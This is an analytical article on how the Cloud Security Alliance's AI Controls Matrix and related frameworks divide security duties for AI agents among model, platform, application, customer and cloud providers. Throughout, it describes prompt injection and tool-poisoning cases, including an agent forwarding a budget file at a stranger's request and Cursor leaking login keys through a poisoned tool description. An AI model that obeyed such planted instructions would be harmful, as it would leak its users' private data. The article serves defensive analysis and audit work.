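# Shared responsibility matrices for AI: how industry control frameworks divide the security of AI agents

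## What a responsibility matrix is and what an AI agent is made of

A responsibility matrix is a table that assigns each security control or task in a system to one or more of the parties that build, run or use it. The format comes from cloud computing, where one company rents machines or software from another and they must agree on who secures what. Industry bodies now publish such tables for artificial intelligence because AI systems, as Virtualization Review (2026) notes, often spread responsibility across the model, the application, the orchestration layer, the customer's own environment and the underlying cloud. The best known is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which names five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. Microsoft has its own three-layer model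 for dividing tasks between itself and its customers.

AI agents are hard to fit into these tables because their parts usually come from several companies. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. Suppose an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger because it followed instructions in an incoming email. The company that trained the model, the company whose platform ran the loop, the company that wrote the email tool and the company that owned the file may each have done everything they thought was their job.

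### Controls and their owners

A control is a stated safeguard that an organisation must have in place and that an auditor can check. The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such safeguards as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Controls tend to be short. For example, one in AICM contains little more than a requirement for independent audits "according to relevant standards at least annually".

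The control owner is the party that must carry out the control. Two parties can own the same control but have different duties. For example, under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the companies that supply the AI hire qualified outside assessors for the annual audit, while the customer reads the report, looks for gaps that affect its own use and raises them.

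The simplest matrix has a row for each control and a column for each party, and each cell is marked owned, shared or not applicable. The three rows below are simplified from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026), which covers ordinary cloud services. CCM is the Cloud Controls Matrix, the Alliance's older catalogue of 207 controls.

| Control | Cloud service provider | Customer |
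|---|---|---|
| Protect the data centre's buildings and equipment | Owned | Not applicable |
| Vet and train staff | Shared | Shared |
| Define user roles and access permissions | Not applicable | Owned |

Only the provider can lock the doors of its data centre, so the customer has no controls to implement in that row, though the Alliance still expects the customer to verify that the provider complies. Each company vets and trains its own staff. The provider supplies access tools, and the customer uses them to control which of its employees may see the payroll.

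The real spreadsheet is laid out slightly differently, with a column for each type of cloud service and cells that name the owner: "CSP-Owned" for the cloud service provider, "CSC-Owned" for the cloud service customer, or "Shared". "Shared" means that both parties have work to do, but it doesn't specify which work. The Alliance's guidance therefore splits it into "independent" and "dependent". Staff vetting is independent, since neither company needs the other for it. Investigating a security incident seems closer to dependent, because the provider may see where an attack came from, while the customer knows its own data, settings and users.

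All these marks describe typical ownership. The Alliance warns that the actual division varies by service and asks each provider to specify its own. Providers can do this in a companion questionnaire of 283 questions, which has room to describe the customer's part. This detail matters because, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned cloud users, security gaps arise when customers assume the provider is securing something that they are responsible for securing themselves.

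Cloud computing has three standard types of service, and the customer does less of the security work under each successive type. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and networks and secures most of what it puts on them. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also looks after the operating system, and the customer looks after its own application. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished program, such as webmail, and the provider manages nearly all changes to it. *Cloud Computing Shared Security Models* (2019), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, assigns responsibility mostly to the customer under IaaS and mostly to the provider under SaaS. Microsoft tells customers that they always keep responsibility for their data, endpoints, accounts and access management. This division is easy to apply because the technology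 is built in layers, so the provider can secure the layers below a given point and the customer can secure those above it.

### The parts of an agent

Such a line is harder to draw through an agent. Microsoft's incident response team describes a finance department that builds an agent to help its analysts with suppliers' invoices. The department builds it in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents, and connects it to three tools: a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook connector for correspondence, and an outside company's service that checks bank details against a reference database.

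When an analyst asks about a supplier, the orchestration loop, which is ordinary software, collects the question, the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the agent), anything relevant in memory and a description of each available tool. It sends all of this to the model as text. The model returns text that is either a reply for the analyst or a request to call a tool with certain inputs. If it is a request, the loop calls the tool using credentials that the tool accepts, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply. The model's output therefore determines what the loop does in the database, even though the model has no direct access to it.

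| Part | What it contributes | Who typically supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text, writes replies and tool requests | A model developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Whoever builds the agent: a software company or the customer |
| Orchestration loop | Assembles the text, carries out tool calls | A platform vendor, or the builder of the application |
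| Retrieved data | Emails, records, documents, web pages | The customer's own systems, and outsiders who write to them |
| Tools and their descriptions | Actions the agent can take, and text on when to use them | The platform vendor, other software companies, or the customer |
| Credentials | Permission to act in other systems | The customer's administrators, or the user who signs in |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier sessions | The platform stores them; users, tools and the model fill them |
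| User | The request | The customer's staff, or the public |

A cloud provider usually supplies the machines that most of these components run on. In the finance example, Microsoft supplies the platform, the customer builds the application itself, and an outside company supplies one of the three tools. Retrieved data differs from the other rows in the table because anyone who can email the department can get text into the model's input.

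Agents increasingly get their tools through one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an application discover the tools that another party's server offers and call them on the model's behalf. Under MCP's rules, the server sends a name for each tool, usually a plain-language description, and a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts.

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth for the year. An unknown share of these downloads comes from automated builds, so the count is a poor guide to the number of agents in use, but it does suggest that connecting agents to third-party tools has become routine. Companies such as Figma, Supabase and Honeycomb offer MCP servers for their own products. Cloudflare lets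 customers run their MCP servers on its machines, and a smaller firm, Manufact, hosts thousands of them. So the tool supplier, meaning whoever writes or runs the tool, may be two companies.

### Injected instructions

Suppose an AI office assistant can read its user's email and open files on a shared drive. The user asks it to summarize the morning's messages, one of which comes from an outside sender and ends by asking any assistant that reads it to forward the budget file to the sender's address. A person would ignore this odd request, but an agent may forward the file. The request is an injected instruction, which is text planted in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as a command. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

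The email is an example of indirect injection. The attacker leaves text where the agent will find it, and an innocent user triggers the attack. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a shopper who tells a retailer's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund. The difference affects who can defend against the attack. A retailer can treat every shopper as a possible cheat and give the chatbot no power to pay out money. But the office assistant needs its user's permissions to be useful, and an indirect attack uses those permissions.

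The weakness arises because models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) wrote in March that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. The software developer Simon Willison wrote a year earlier that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes.

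How much harm follows depends on what else the agent can do. Microsoft notes that an injected instruction can bias the output of a program that only summarises, but can trigger an action in an agent. The MCP project's post discusses Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three, through the shared drive, the inbox and the forward button respectively. Researchers have demonstrated the same risk with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. None of the tools in such a chain needs to be faulty. An email search tool can be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another, and its supplier generally can't know which other tools a customer has connected.

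So it is not obvious which party is best placed to act. A model provider can train its model to resist planted commands, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Once the agent has read outside text, the application around the model can treat the session as tainted and require a person to approve any risky action. For a guarantee that data cannot leave, the MCP project points to network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. For the finance agent, Microsoft recommends a filter on the text that tools return, a block on sensitive data in outgoing calls, and human approval for high-impact actions. Microsoft makes all of these products, but the customer has to configure them.

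### Tool integrity

Tool integrity means that a tool, its description and its output are what the approving party believes them to be. It can fail in three ways.

A tool's description can be dishonest from the start. The standard demonstration comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which wrote a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a "sidenote". The description contained hidden instructions to read the user's private login keys, pass them along as the sidenote, and cover this with a chatty explanation of arithmetic. Cursor, a popular coding agent, complied. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the keys. In another test, the adding tool's description included a rule about a separate, trusted email tool, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. This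 attack worked even if the malicious tool never ran, because the model had read its description. These results date from April 2025 and may not hold for Cursor now, but agents still read descriptions in the same way.

The description can also change after approval, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". In Microsoft's finance example, a developer at the outside company pushes an update that keeps the tool's name and visible summary but adds to the description an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the next bank-detail check. The update doesn't trigger a new approval request. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent sends the summary along with the check, and the server returns a plausible answer while logging the invoices for the attacker. Every step stays within the agent's normal permissions. Microsoft presents this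 as an attack pattern and names no victim, though it reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026. Invariant Labs recommends pinning the tool, which means storing a digital fingerprint of the approved description and refusing any other. Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed description as strictly as a changed system prompt. Pinning covers only the description, so it doesn't detect a change in the behaviour of a server on someone else's machine if the description stays the same.

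The last failure is poisoned output, in which the tool's description is accurate and unchanged but its result contains a planted instruction. The tool's operator may have put it there, or it may be in a stranger's email that a mail-search tool returns. In the second case, the agent is under attack even though the tool worked as intended.

Tool integrity and injection overlap here, and Invariant Labs classes a poisoned description as a form of indirect injection. They are still worth separating because a safeguard against one may not protect against the other. A fingerprint catches a rewritten description but not a hostile email. A filter may stop the email, but it doesn't show the customer whether anyone has checked who runs the bank-detail service.

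The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification roughly divides security work between servers and applications. Servers must sanitise what their tools return, and applications should check those results before passing them to the model. Descriptions of a tool's behaviour count as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each application decides which servers to trust. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so companies have to rely on contracts, audits and responsibility matrices to hold someone to the work. A company about to connect an agent to its invoices would want any such matrix to specify who must handle injected instructions and who must vouch for the tools.

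## How the AI Controls Matrix assigns controls to five roles

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the Cloud Security Alliance's extension of its Cloud Controls Matrix to AI. It replaces the single provider role with four provider roles and keeps a single customer role. Most of its controls come from the Cloud Controls Matrix, and parts of the guidance for the new roles still read as if they were written for cloud computing.

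### Version 1.0 and version 1.1

Version 1.0 of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) came out on 9 July 2025. It has 243 controls in 18 domains, each covering one subject. A control's code combines its domain's initials with a number, so AIS-09 is the ninth control in Application and Interface Security, and STA-05 is the fifth in the supply chain domain.

Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the Alliance's announcement, describes AICM as a superset of the current Cloud Controls Matrix. The cloud matrix has 207 controls, so about 40 of AICM's must be additions for AI. Thirteen of these form a new domain, Model Security, which covers, for example, tampering with a model and theft of its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The others are listed among the older controls and include AIS-13, on isolating an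 agent's tools, and AIS-15, on separating instructions from data.

So about five in six AICM controls would apply to any cloud service. A company that already follows the cloud catalogue can therefore extend its existing controls. It also means that only a few of the spreadsheet's many rows cover weaknesses specific to agents.

The Alliance also publishes comparisons with other frameworks, which should save companies from gathering the same evidence twice. By its count, 85 of the 247 controls have no counterpart in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and another 112 have only a partial one. Bregkou says this is because the Act focuses on duties such as transparency and human oversight and leaves data centres, encryption and staff devices to other rules. Version 1.1 adds a comparison with AIUC-1, a security standard for agents.

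Each row of the spreadsheet has the text of a control and five attributes:

- **Control type** separates safeguards specific to AI from those that cloud services need as well.
- **Applicability and ownership** records which parties the control falls to.
- **Architectural relevance** gives the part of the system that the control concerns, such as the network or the data.
- **Lifecycle relevance** gives the stage at which it matters, from preparation to retirement.
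- **Threat category** gives the dangers it addresses, such as data poisoning.

A company is supposed to list its AI systems, choose the controls that fit its role and those systems, put the controls in place, and check itself with a questionnaire. It therefore needs to know its role before it can choose controls.

### The five roles

The Alliance defines each role in one sentence, usually by what the company does and what it is responsible for.

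| Role | What it does | Responsibility in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes foundational or fine-tuned models | None stated |
| Orchestrated service provider | Provides AI platforms and orchestration layers that integrate and govern models in businesses | Controls against the security, privacy and compliance risks of generative AI |
| Application provider | Builds end-user applications on top of models | Controls in its own infrastructure and in the products and services it offers |
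| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | Controls against the risks of generative AI within its own organisation |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure that hosts AI systems | Controls against risks in the cloud services it provides |

As the last column shows, the model provider's definition mentions no responsibility, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) repeat the wording. Model providers still have responsibilities, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* cover all 18 domains. Every other definition that states a responsibility limits it to a company's own products, its own organisation or its own cloud services, except the orchestrated service provider's, which sets no limit. The vendor of an agent platform could take that definition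 to cover anything that goes wrong with a model on the platform, or only faults in the platform itself.

The definitions also overlap. A hospital group that fine-tunes an open model on its own records and sends it to its clinics is a model provider only if this internal use counts as having "distributed" the model. A software company may sell a finished customer-service agent that buyers can connect to their own databases. The agent is an end-user application, but the connections look more like a layer that integrates models into a business.

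The overlap that matters most for agents is between the AI customer and the application provider. The finance department in Microsoft's invoice example is an AI customer because it uses someone else's platform, and also an application provider because it builds an application for its own analysts. I think the definitions work best when applied to one relationship at a time, so that the same company can be a customer to its supplier and a provider to its users.

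No definition describes a company whose only part in an agent is to write or run a tool.

### Who owns a control

The Cloud Security Alliance's download page mentions the ownership column but does not list its possible values. Much of the division is visible in the Alliance's implementation guidelines, because it publishes a separate set for each role and tags the passages that several roles share. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) use three main groupings.

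| Who shares the guidance | Examples |
|---|---|
| All five roles | Incident response, supply chain controls, security boundaries for agents (AIS-11) |
| The four providers, without the AI customer | Most of application security, including AIS-09, AIS-13 and AIS-15 |
| Model, orchestrated service and application providers | Independent audits, secure software development |

A tag shows only which roles have work to do. A separate passage for each role is meant to explain how its work differs from the others', but some passages add much more than others. Under A&A-02, on the annual independent audit, the passage for orchestrated service providers repeats the shared text. Under A&A-03, on risk-based audit planning, it directs them to the security of model-serving systems and the separation of customers' workloads from one another.

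A&A-02 is a useful control to follow across the roles because its requirement is so simple.

| Role | What A&A-02 involves |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Hire qualified outside assessors to examine the components, processes and data it is responsible for |
| Orchestrated service provider | The same, for its platform |
| Application provider | The same, for its application |
| AI customer | Read suppliers' audit reports and raise gaps; also commission audits of its own use of AI |
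| Cloud service provider | Not in the group that shares the guidance |

The three AI companies can each do their part alone, which the cloud catalogue calls "independent" sharing. The cloud service provider is probably not exempt, even though it is absent here, because AICM contains the whole cloud catalogue and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) cover audits of infrastructure, customer separation, logging and supply chain assurance.

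The customer's row combines two Cloud Security Alliance documents. The implementation guidelines have the customer review its suppliers' audits. But under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor should confirm that the customer does not rely solely on those audits, and should look for independent assessments of the customer's own settings and its use of the shared responsibility model.

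The matrix leaves organisations to settle who owns each control in a particular service. STA-05 requires each organisation to set out the shared ownership of all AICM controls, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a document that maps each control to specific roles, responsibilities and escalation routes. STA-04 requires suppliers to explain the division to their customers. For orchestrated service providers, the recommended split makes the provider responsible for service integration and platform management, and the customer responsible for application security, user management and correct configuration.

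STA-04 assigns application security to whoever buys the platform, but under the tags the platform company shares most of the application security controls. The two are compatible if the platform company secures its own interfaces and the buyer secures what it builds on them, but for an agent, the parties need to agree on where that boundary lies.

It is also somewhat unclear what the parties are meant to write down. In the text of STA-02, SSRM stands for Shared Security Responsibility Model, the division of work between companies. In the guidance directly below, it stands for "Supply Chain Security Risk Management", and much of what follows is about assessing suppliers. A company could assess all its suppliers without agreeing with any of them on who checks the text that a tool returns.

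### What orchestration means in the guidance

Orchestration in an agent is the work of the loop that runs the model and its tools, but the word has an older meaning in data centres, where it refers to scheduling computing work. Kubernetes, the best-known software for this, assigns programs to machines, restarts programs that fail and adds copies when demand rises. A service mesh manages and encrypts the traffic between those programs.

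Much of the Cloud Security Alliance's advice for orchestrated service providers is about data-centre orchestration. It recommends Kubernetes or service meshes for deploying applications securely (AIS-06), fixing vulnerabilities (AIS-07) and automating checks on input (AIS-09). For source code (AIS-12), its example of orchestration code is a Kubernetes configuration file. In the supply chain domain, it says a provider's inventory of components (STA-09) should include Helm charts, which are packages for installing software on Kubernetes. Even for AIS-13, which covers the tools and plugins that agents use, the examples are "scaling tools, monitoring plugins".

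A service mesh can reject input from a program that isn't authorized to send it, or limit how many messages arrive in a minute. In the office assistant example, however, the email with the planted request reaches the model through the mail tool, which is authorized to send it. The message is well formed and the traffic is normal, so the mesh would let it through.

The advice still applies to agent platforms, because they run on machines and their vendors must keep customers' workloads apart. The advice is not exhaustive, and the controls themselves are broad enough to cover an agent's loop. But a vendor could adopt every Kubernetes recommendation without changing that loop.

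A few passages are more relevant to agents. Under STA-10, the provider should compare the outputs of different models in a pipeline to detect anomalies, and switch to a backup if a model shows signs of poisoning. STA-12 recommends contracts that define security responsibilities "across chained services or APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). Under SEF-09, the provider should record incidents in which someone exploits the trust between connected components. An agent that passes a tool's output to a model, and the model's request to another tool, is a chain of this kind. These passages cover monitoring, contracts and record-keeping, but not how the loop should treat text from outside.

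The supply chain domain also gives orchestrated service providers advice that seems meant for firms that hire people to label training data. Providers should have procedures for checking the quality of data annotation and moderation (STA-02), manage the risks of "temporary and distributed workforces" (STA-03), control access to annotation systems (STA-06) and rehearse for a breach of a labelling platform or a leak by a subcontractor (STA-13). These tasks have little to do with the Alliance's definition of the role, which covers platforms that integrate and govern models.

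STA-05, the control on ownership, mixes these businesses in one list, perhaps because different people drafted different passages. Its advice to orchestrated service providers first covers the boundaries between client data, workforce management and service quality, then which of the provider's teams should manage its connections to model providers and which should keep customers separate from one another. Two companies could both call themselves orchestrated service providers, follow the parts of the guidance that fit their business, and have almost no work in common.

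### Companies with several roles

Large suppliers often hold several roles at once. Google trains the Gemini models, sells a platform for building agents on them, rents out the machines that run them and offers finished applications. A small company can also hold more than one role, as when the finance department builds an agent for its own staff.

AICM's controls on shared responsibility, STA-02 to STA-07, contain no rule for companies that hold more than one role. Bregkou advises companies to choose controls "based on your role and systems", using the singular "role". The natural reading is that a company follows the guidance for every role it holds and does the work common to all of them once. STA-05 helps somewhat by recommending that a company divide ownership among its own teams.

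This reading works less well for a large supplier, because AICM relies on dealings between companies to check each one's work. Under STA-11, the orchestrated service provider's contracts with model providers should cover model updates and other security obligations. Under STA-14, the orchestrated service provider gives the application provider evidence of its own and its suppliers' security. If one company trains the model, runs the platform and sells the application, there is no contract between separate parties, and no outsider asks for the evidence until the finished product reaches the customer. The company may still do all the work, but fewer people could notice if it didn't.

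When a customer builds its own agent, how much it must do depends on the role it assigns itself. Most of the guidance on application security excludes AI customers unless it specifies otherwise. If the finance department sees itself only as a customer, it may conclude that other companies are responsible for checking input and isolating tools. If it also sees itself as an application provider, it shares responsibility for both. The second view fits the definitions better, since the department has built an application for end users. But people who quickly assemble an agent from ready-made parts may not think of themselves as software developers.

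### What stands behind a claim of compliance

A company reports how it meets AICM's controls in a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has 320 questions. A typical question is whether the company reviews its audit policies annually. The company answers yes or no, and there is a section for justification and evidence.

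Companies can publish their results through STAR for AI, an assurance programme with a public registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Getting Ready for STAR for AI 42001* gave 23 October 2025 as the start of Level 1, a self-assessment in which a company fills in and submits the AI-CAIQ. The company can also have the quality of its answers scored by Valid-AI-ted, an automated service, to earn a badge. The service can presumably catch vague or incomplete answers, but it seems less likely to catch false ones because it assesses the questionnaire and not the product.

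Neither path involves an outside auditor, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among the things a company receives after automated validation. A buyer who sees the word "certification" should therefore check the level.

Level 2, which began on 20 November 2025, involves a third party. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes an initial version whose requirements included a completed AI-CAIQ and a certificate from an accredited body for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate showed that the company had a system for managing AI, but not that each AICM control was in place. By the Alliance's comparison, 97 of AICM's 247 controls go partly beyond ISO/IEC 42001, and five go wholly beyond it.

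The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* has since widened and now offers four routes to Level 2. Three use ISO/IEC 42001, the general information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or both. The fourth uses SOC 2, an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls. Every route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed the automated scoring. For the ISO routes, an Alliance submission guide requires the auditor, not the company, to file the certification. The Alliance now describes the ISO/IEC 42001 route as showing that the additional AICM controls "are implemented and assessed", a much stronger claim than a company's own answers can support.

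Even a Level 2 listing covers only the service the auditor examined. A customer whose agent combines a model, a platform and several tools would need to check the assurance for each. A supplier's tool can also change between audits.

A buyer may learn little from a Level 1 entry in the registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) covers a OneShield product that applies AI to insurance work such as claims and billing. The page gives a description, a listing date of 4 November 2025 and the version of the questionnaire, but no answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026), for an Australian product, follows the same pattern. In announcing its own Level 1 listing, Breakout Learning says it completed a self-assessment. It summarises the subjects as model governance, data handling, explainability and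 risk mitigation, which are too general to show how it protects an agent.

An answer would probably be most useful for the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for celerity platform* (2026). The platform takes in freight forwarders' emails, turns them into structured data and lets staff query the data through an AI assistant. Outsiders can put text in front of the model by emailing a freight forwarder. A buyer would want to know how the company answered on AIS-15, and on AIS-13 if the assistant uses tools.

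These pages don't show any named company's answers on either control. The Alliance says the registry publishes the documents that companies submit, so a buyer may be able to obtain the completed questionnaires. They would be for an older edition, since all three entries date from before version 1.1. A "yes" on AIS-15 would assure a buyer of no more than the control requires of that company.

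## Injected instructions in the AI Controls Matrix

Three controls in AICM apply most directly to injected instructions: AIS-09 (input validation), AIS-10 (output validation) and AIS-15 (prompt differentiation, the model's ability to distinguish different kinds of text). In the office assistant example, AIS-09 might stop the planted email before it reaches the model. AIS-15 might lead the model to treat the email as text to summarise rather than as instructions to follow. If both fail, AIS-10 might stop the budget file from being sent.

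The shared guidance for all three controls excludes the AI customer "unless otherwise specified", as it does for most of AICM's application security controls. The guidance describes each company's share of the work in much more detail for some controls than for others.

### AIS-09: input validation

AIS-09 requires a company to validate, filter, modify or block input, as necessary, against "adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour". The company judges what is necessary by its own policies and the law. This wording covers an email containing injected instructions, but also a corrupted file or messages from an abusive customer, so how the control applies depends largely on what each party counts as its input.

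The guidance for providers is repetitive. On the page for model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance gives six shared points (define the scope, assign roles, document the process, review it at least once a year, train staff, and test), then one paragraph specific to model providers, then the same six points again. The pages for platform and application providers repeat this text, changing only the provider-specific paragraph, which is one of thirteen.

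| Role | What it should validate | Examples of dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, model inputs, API requests | Data poisoning, model inversion, biased datasets |
| Orchestrated service provider | API inputs, runtime settings, data passing between services | API abuse, misconfiguration, disrupted service |
| Application provider | User inputs, login data, the application's own APIs | Cross-site scripting, SQL injection, unauthorised access |
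| AI customer | Its providers' validation, and the links to its own systems | Adversarial or faulty inputs |

Model inversion is an attempt to work out a model's training data from its answers. Cross-site scripting plants code in a web page, and SQL injection plants database commands in an input such as a search box. Web developers have dealt with both for over twenty years. Prompt injection is not among the examples for any role, but the shared points refer companies to the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in language model applications, where prompt injection comes first.

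The paragraphs divide the work by location, and each company checks what enters its own part of the system. This is of limited help with the planted email, because the email enters every part. A stranger sends it to the customer's mailbox, the mail tool passes it to the platform, the application puts it into a prompt, and the model reads it. The platform vendor could class it as data passing between services, and the model provider could class it as model input. The application provider might take "user inputs" to mean only what the user typed. All of them could run a filter, or each could assume that another company does. Filters also block some genuine messages, which gives each company a reason to leave strict filtering to another.

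The instructions for auditors are more up to date about attacks. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, an auditor looks for defences against manipulation through wording, code, unusual tokens, images and other languages. The auditor also looks for regular red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. An application provider that had followed only its own implementation paragraph would have guarded against SQL injection, but an auditor would also ask about adversarial tokens.

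But the auditing guidelines don't divide the work much better. All four roles have six checks in nearly the same order: a documented process, a working mechanism, red teaming, improvements based on what the red team finds, monitoring, and updates. The checks differ mainly in where the auditor looks. The model provider's checks concern the model, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* direct the auditor to interfaces and "service orchestration points". For the planted email, an auditor could find a filter at one company and none at the next, and AIS-09 would provide no basis for deciding whether one filter was enough.

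### A customer that AIS-09 both excludes and audits

The customer's responsibilities are less clear. In its implementation guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance asks the customer to assess how its providers validate input and whether the service connects safely to the customer's systems. But it tells the customer's auditor to look for the customer's own policies on adversarial input, its own validation mechanisms, and regular red teaming that leads to improvements in them. A law firm that subscribes to a finished assistant could follow all the implementation guidance for customers and still fail the audit.

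The audit text may be where the Alliance "otherwise specifies" the customer's duties. That is the most literal reading, but it would mean that the implementation guidance for customers leaves out their biggest task. Alternatively, someone may have adapted the providers' audit points for customers without checking the implementation guidance, which would explain why the lists match so closely.

A more useful explanation is that the two documents describe different customers. The audit points for AIS-09 refer to the customer's "AI application". For AIS-04, on secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance asks the auditor to determine whether the customer develops applications that include AI or only consumes APIs. The AIS-15 audit covers customers' ability to build their own AI models and solutions, and the guidance they give their users. A customer that builds its own AI applications is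 also an application provider, like Microsoft's finance department.

This explanation gives sensible results. The finance department chooses the tools and writes the system prompt, so it can put a filter between a tool and the model. The law firm never sees the text that its assistant assembles. It could test the assistant by sending planted emails to its own inbox, though it might need the vendor's permission, and it could not repair the filter if the test failed.

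The audit points for AIS-09 contain no exemption for a customer that only buys AI systems, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same law firm. A firm in this position should probably agree with its auditor beforehand on whether it counts as the builder of each AI system.

### AIS-10: output validation

AIS-10 has the same wording as AIS-09, with "output" in place of "input". An agent's output, unlike a chatbot's, includes requests to call tools as well as replies, and an injected instruction does most of its damage through these requests. For example, the planted email does no harm until the model outputs a request for the mail tool to send the budget file.

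A check at this point doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. Ordinary software can hold any request to send an attachment to an outside address until a person approves it. The rule works the same way whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's email, however cleverly the stranger phrased it. But people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

The implementation guidance barely conveys this. The shared points cover "all output types", with API responses, model predictions and user-facing data as examples. That would include requests to tools, but no role's paragraph mentions them.

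- **Model providers** should guard against manipulated predictions, biased or incorrect answers and harmful content.
- **Orchestrated service providers** should check API responses, runtime metrics and data passing between services.
- **Application providers** should check what users see, including for malicious or offensive content.
- **AI customers** should evaluate their providers' checks and handle the outputs they receive securely.

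These paragraphs seem to be written for a system that produces an answer for a person to read or another program to use. The model provider's paragraph recommends fairness checks, which are worth having but would not affect the budget file.

The audits are more relevant because several of them include "excessive agency", OWASP's term for the danger of giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. The Cloud Security Alliance explains it as "autonomous harmful actions" in the audit points for application providers, and also names it in the audits for model providers and AI customers.

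The Cloud Security Alliance's audit points on AIS-10 for orchestrated service providers don't mention "excessive agency." The auditor examines insecure outputs, including those that arise when a platform combines several models or services. The omission is unfortunate because on many platforms the provider's loop carries out the tool calls. An auditor who knows about agents could count tool calls as unsafe outputs, but a provider might also pass by showing a filter that removes malicious code from replies, even if nothing checks whether the agent should be sending an email.

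No single company can do this work well. The model provider doesn't know which addresses belong to the customer. The customer does, and may also know that its finance team never emails budget files to outsiders, but it may have no way to interrupt a call. The platform vendor can interrupt the call but needs the customer to supply the rule. In the cloud catalogue's terms, this is "dependent" sharing, yet each of the three AI companies' paragraphs describes that company's checks as if the company worked alone.

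### AIS-15: prompt differentiation

AIS-15 requires mechanisms that enable the model to "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". The shared points suggest placing markers before and after a block of text (border strings), attaching labels to text (data marking), and using a standard template that puts each kind of text in a fixed place. Providers should also check automatically that the markers are present, test adversarial inputs, and log cases where the model misreads an instruction.

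The division of work is clearer here than under the other two controls, at least in the audits.

| Role | What the implementation guidance suggests | What an auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Markers and templates in the model's input, and tags on training data | The model's design, special tokens, training and stated limitations |
| Orchestrated service provider | Tags on text that passes between components | Separation of data from workflow instructions, and correct formatting for each model |
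| Application provider | Tags on user input in the interface, and templates | How the application assembles prompts and stores system instructions |
| AI customer | Review of its providers' mechanisms | Labels, escaping, separate fields and delimiters in prompts |

Only the model provider can reserve certain tokens for boundaries and train the model to respect them. Ordinary text never converts into the reserved tokens, so an attacker can't forge a boundary by typing one. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's audit points, the auditor examines both measures and checks that the model's documentation discloses known limitations in how well the boundary holds. The other companies are also responsible for what they can control. The application provider has to use the model provider's format correctly, and the platform has to keep up when that format changes.

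The tests are less well matched to what each company can do. The model provider's auditor tries to override system instructions, mostly from the user's side of the conversation, which is direct injection. The platform's auditor inserts "model instructions in data payloads", and the application provider's auditor supplies "instruction-like content in data fields", both of which are much closer to the planted email. So the company that can retrain the model is tested mainly against dishonest users, while the companies tested against hostile documents generally can't retrain it. A model could become very good at resisting a shopper who demands a refund without becoming equally good at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email. A thorough auditor of the model provider would try both, since one of the tests is to imitate boundary markers "within content", which could include a document.

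The customer's audit is the weakest of the four. The Cloud Security Alliance lists seven checks for it. Four concern formatting: whether prompts label each kind of text, whether the system escapes user input (alters special characters so that software does not read them as commands), whether the API has separate fields, and whether delimiters divide the parts. The other three, marked "if applicable", cover the model's resistance to attempts to override its instructions, the visual layout of the interface, and the use of a formal grammar.

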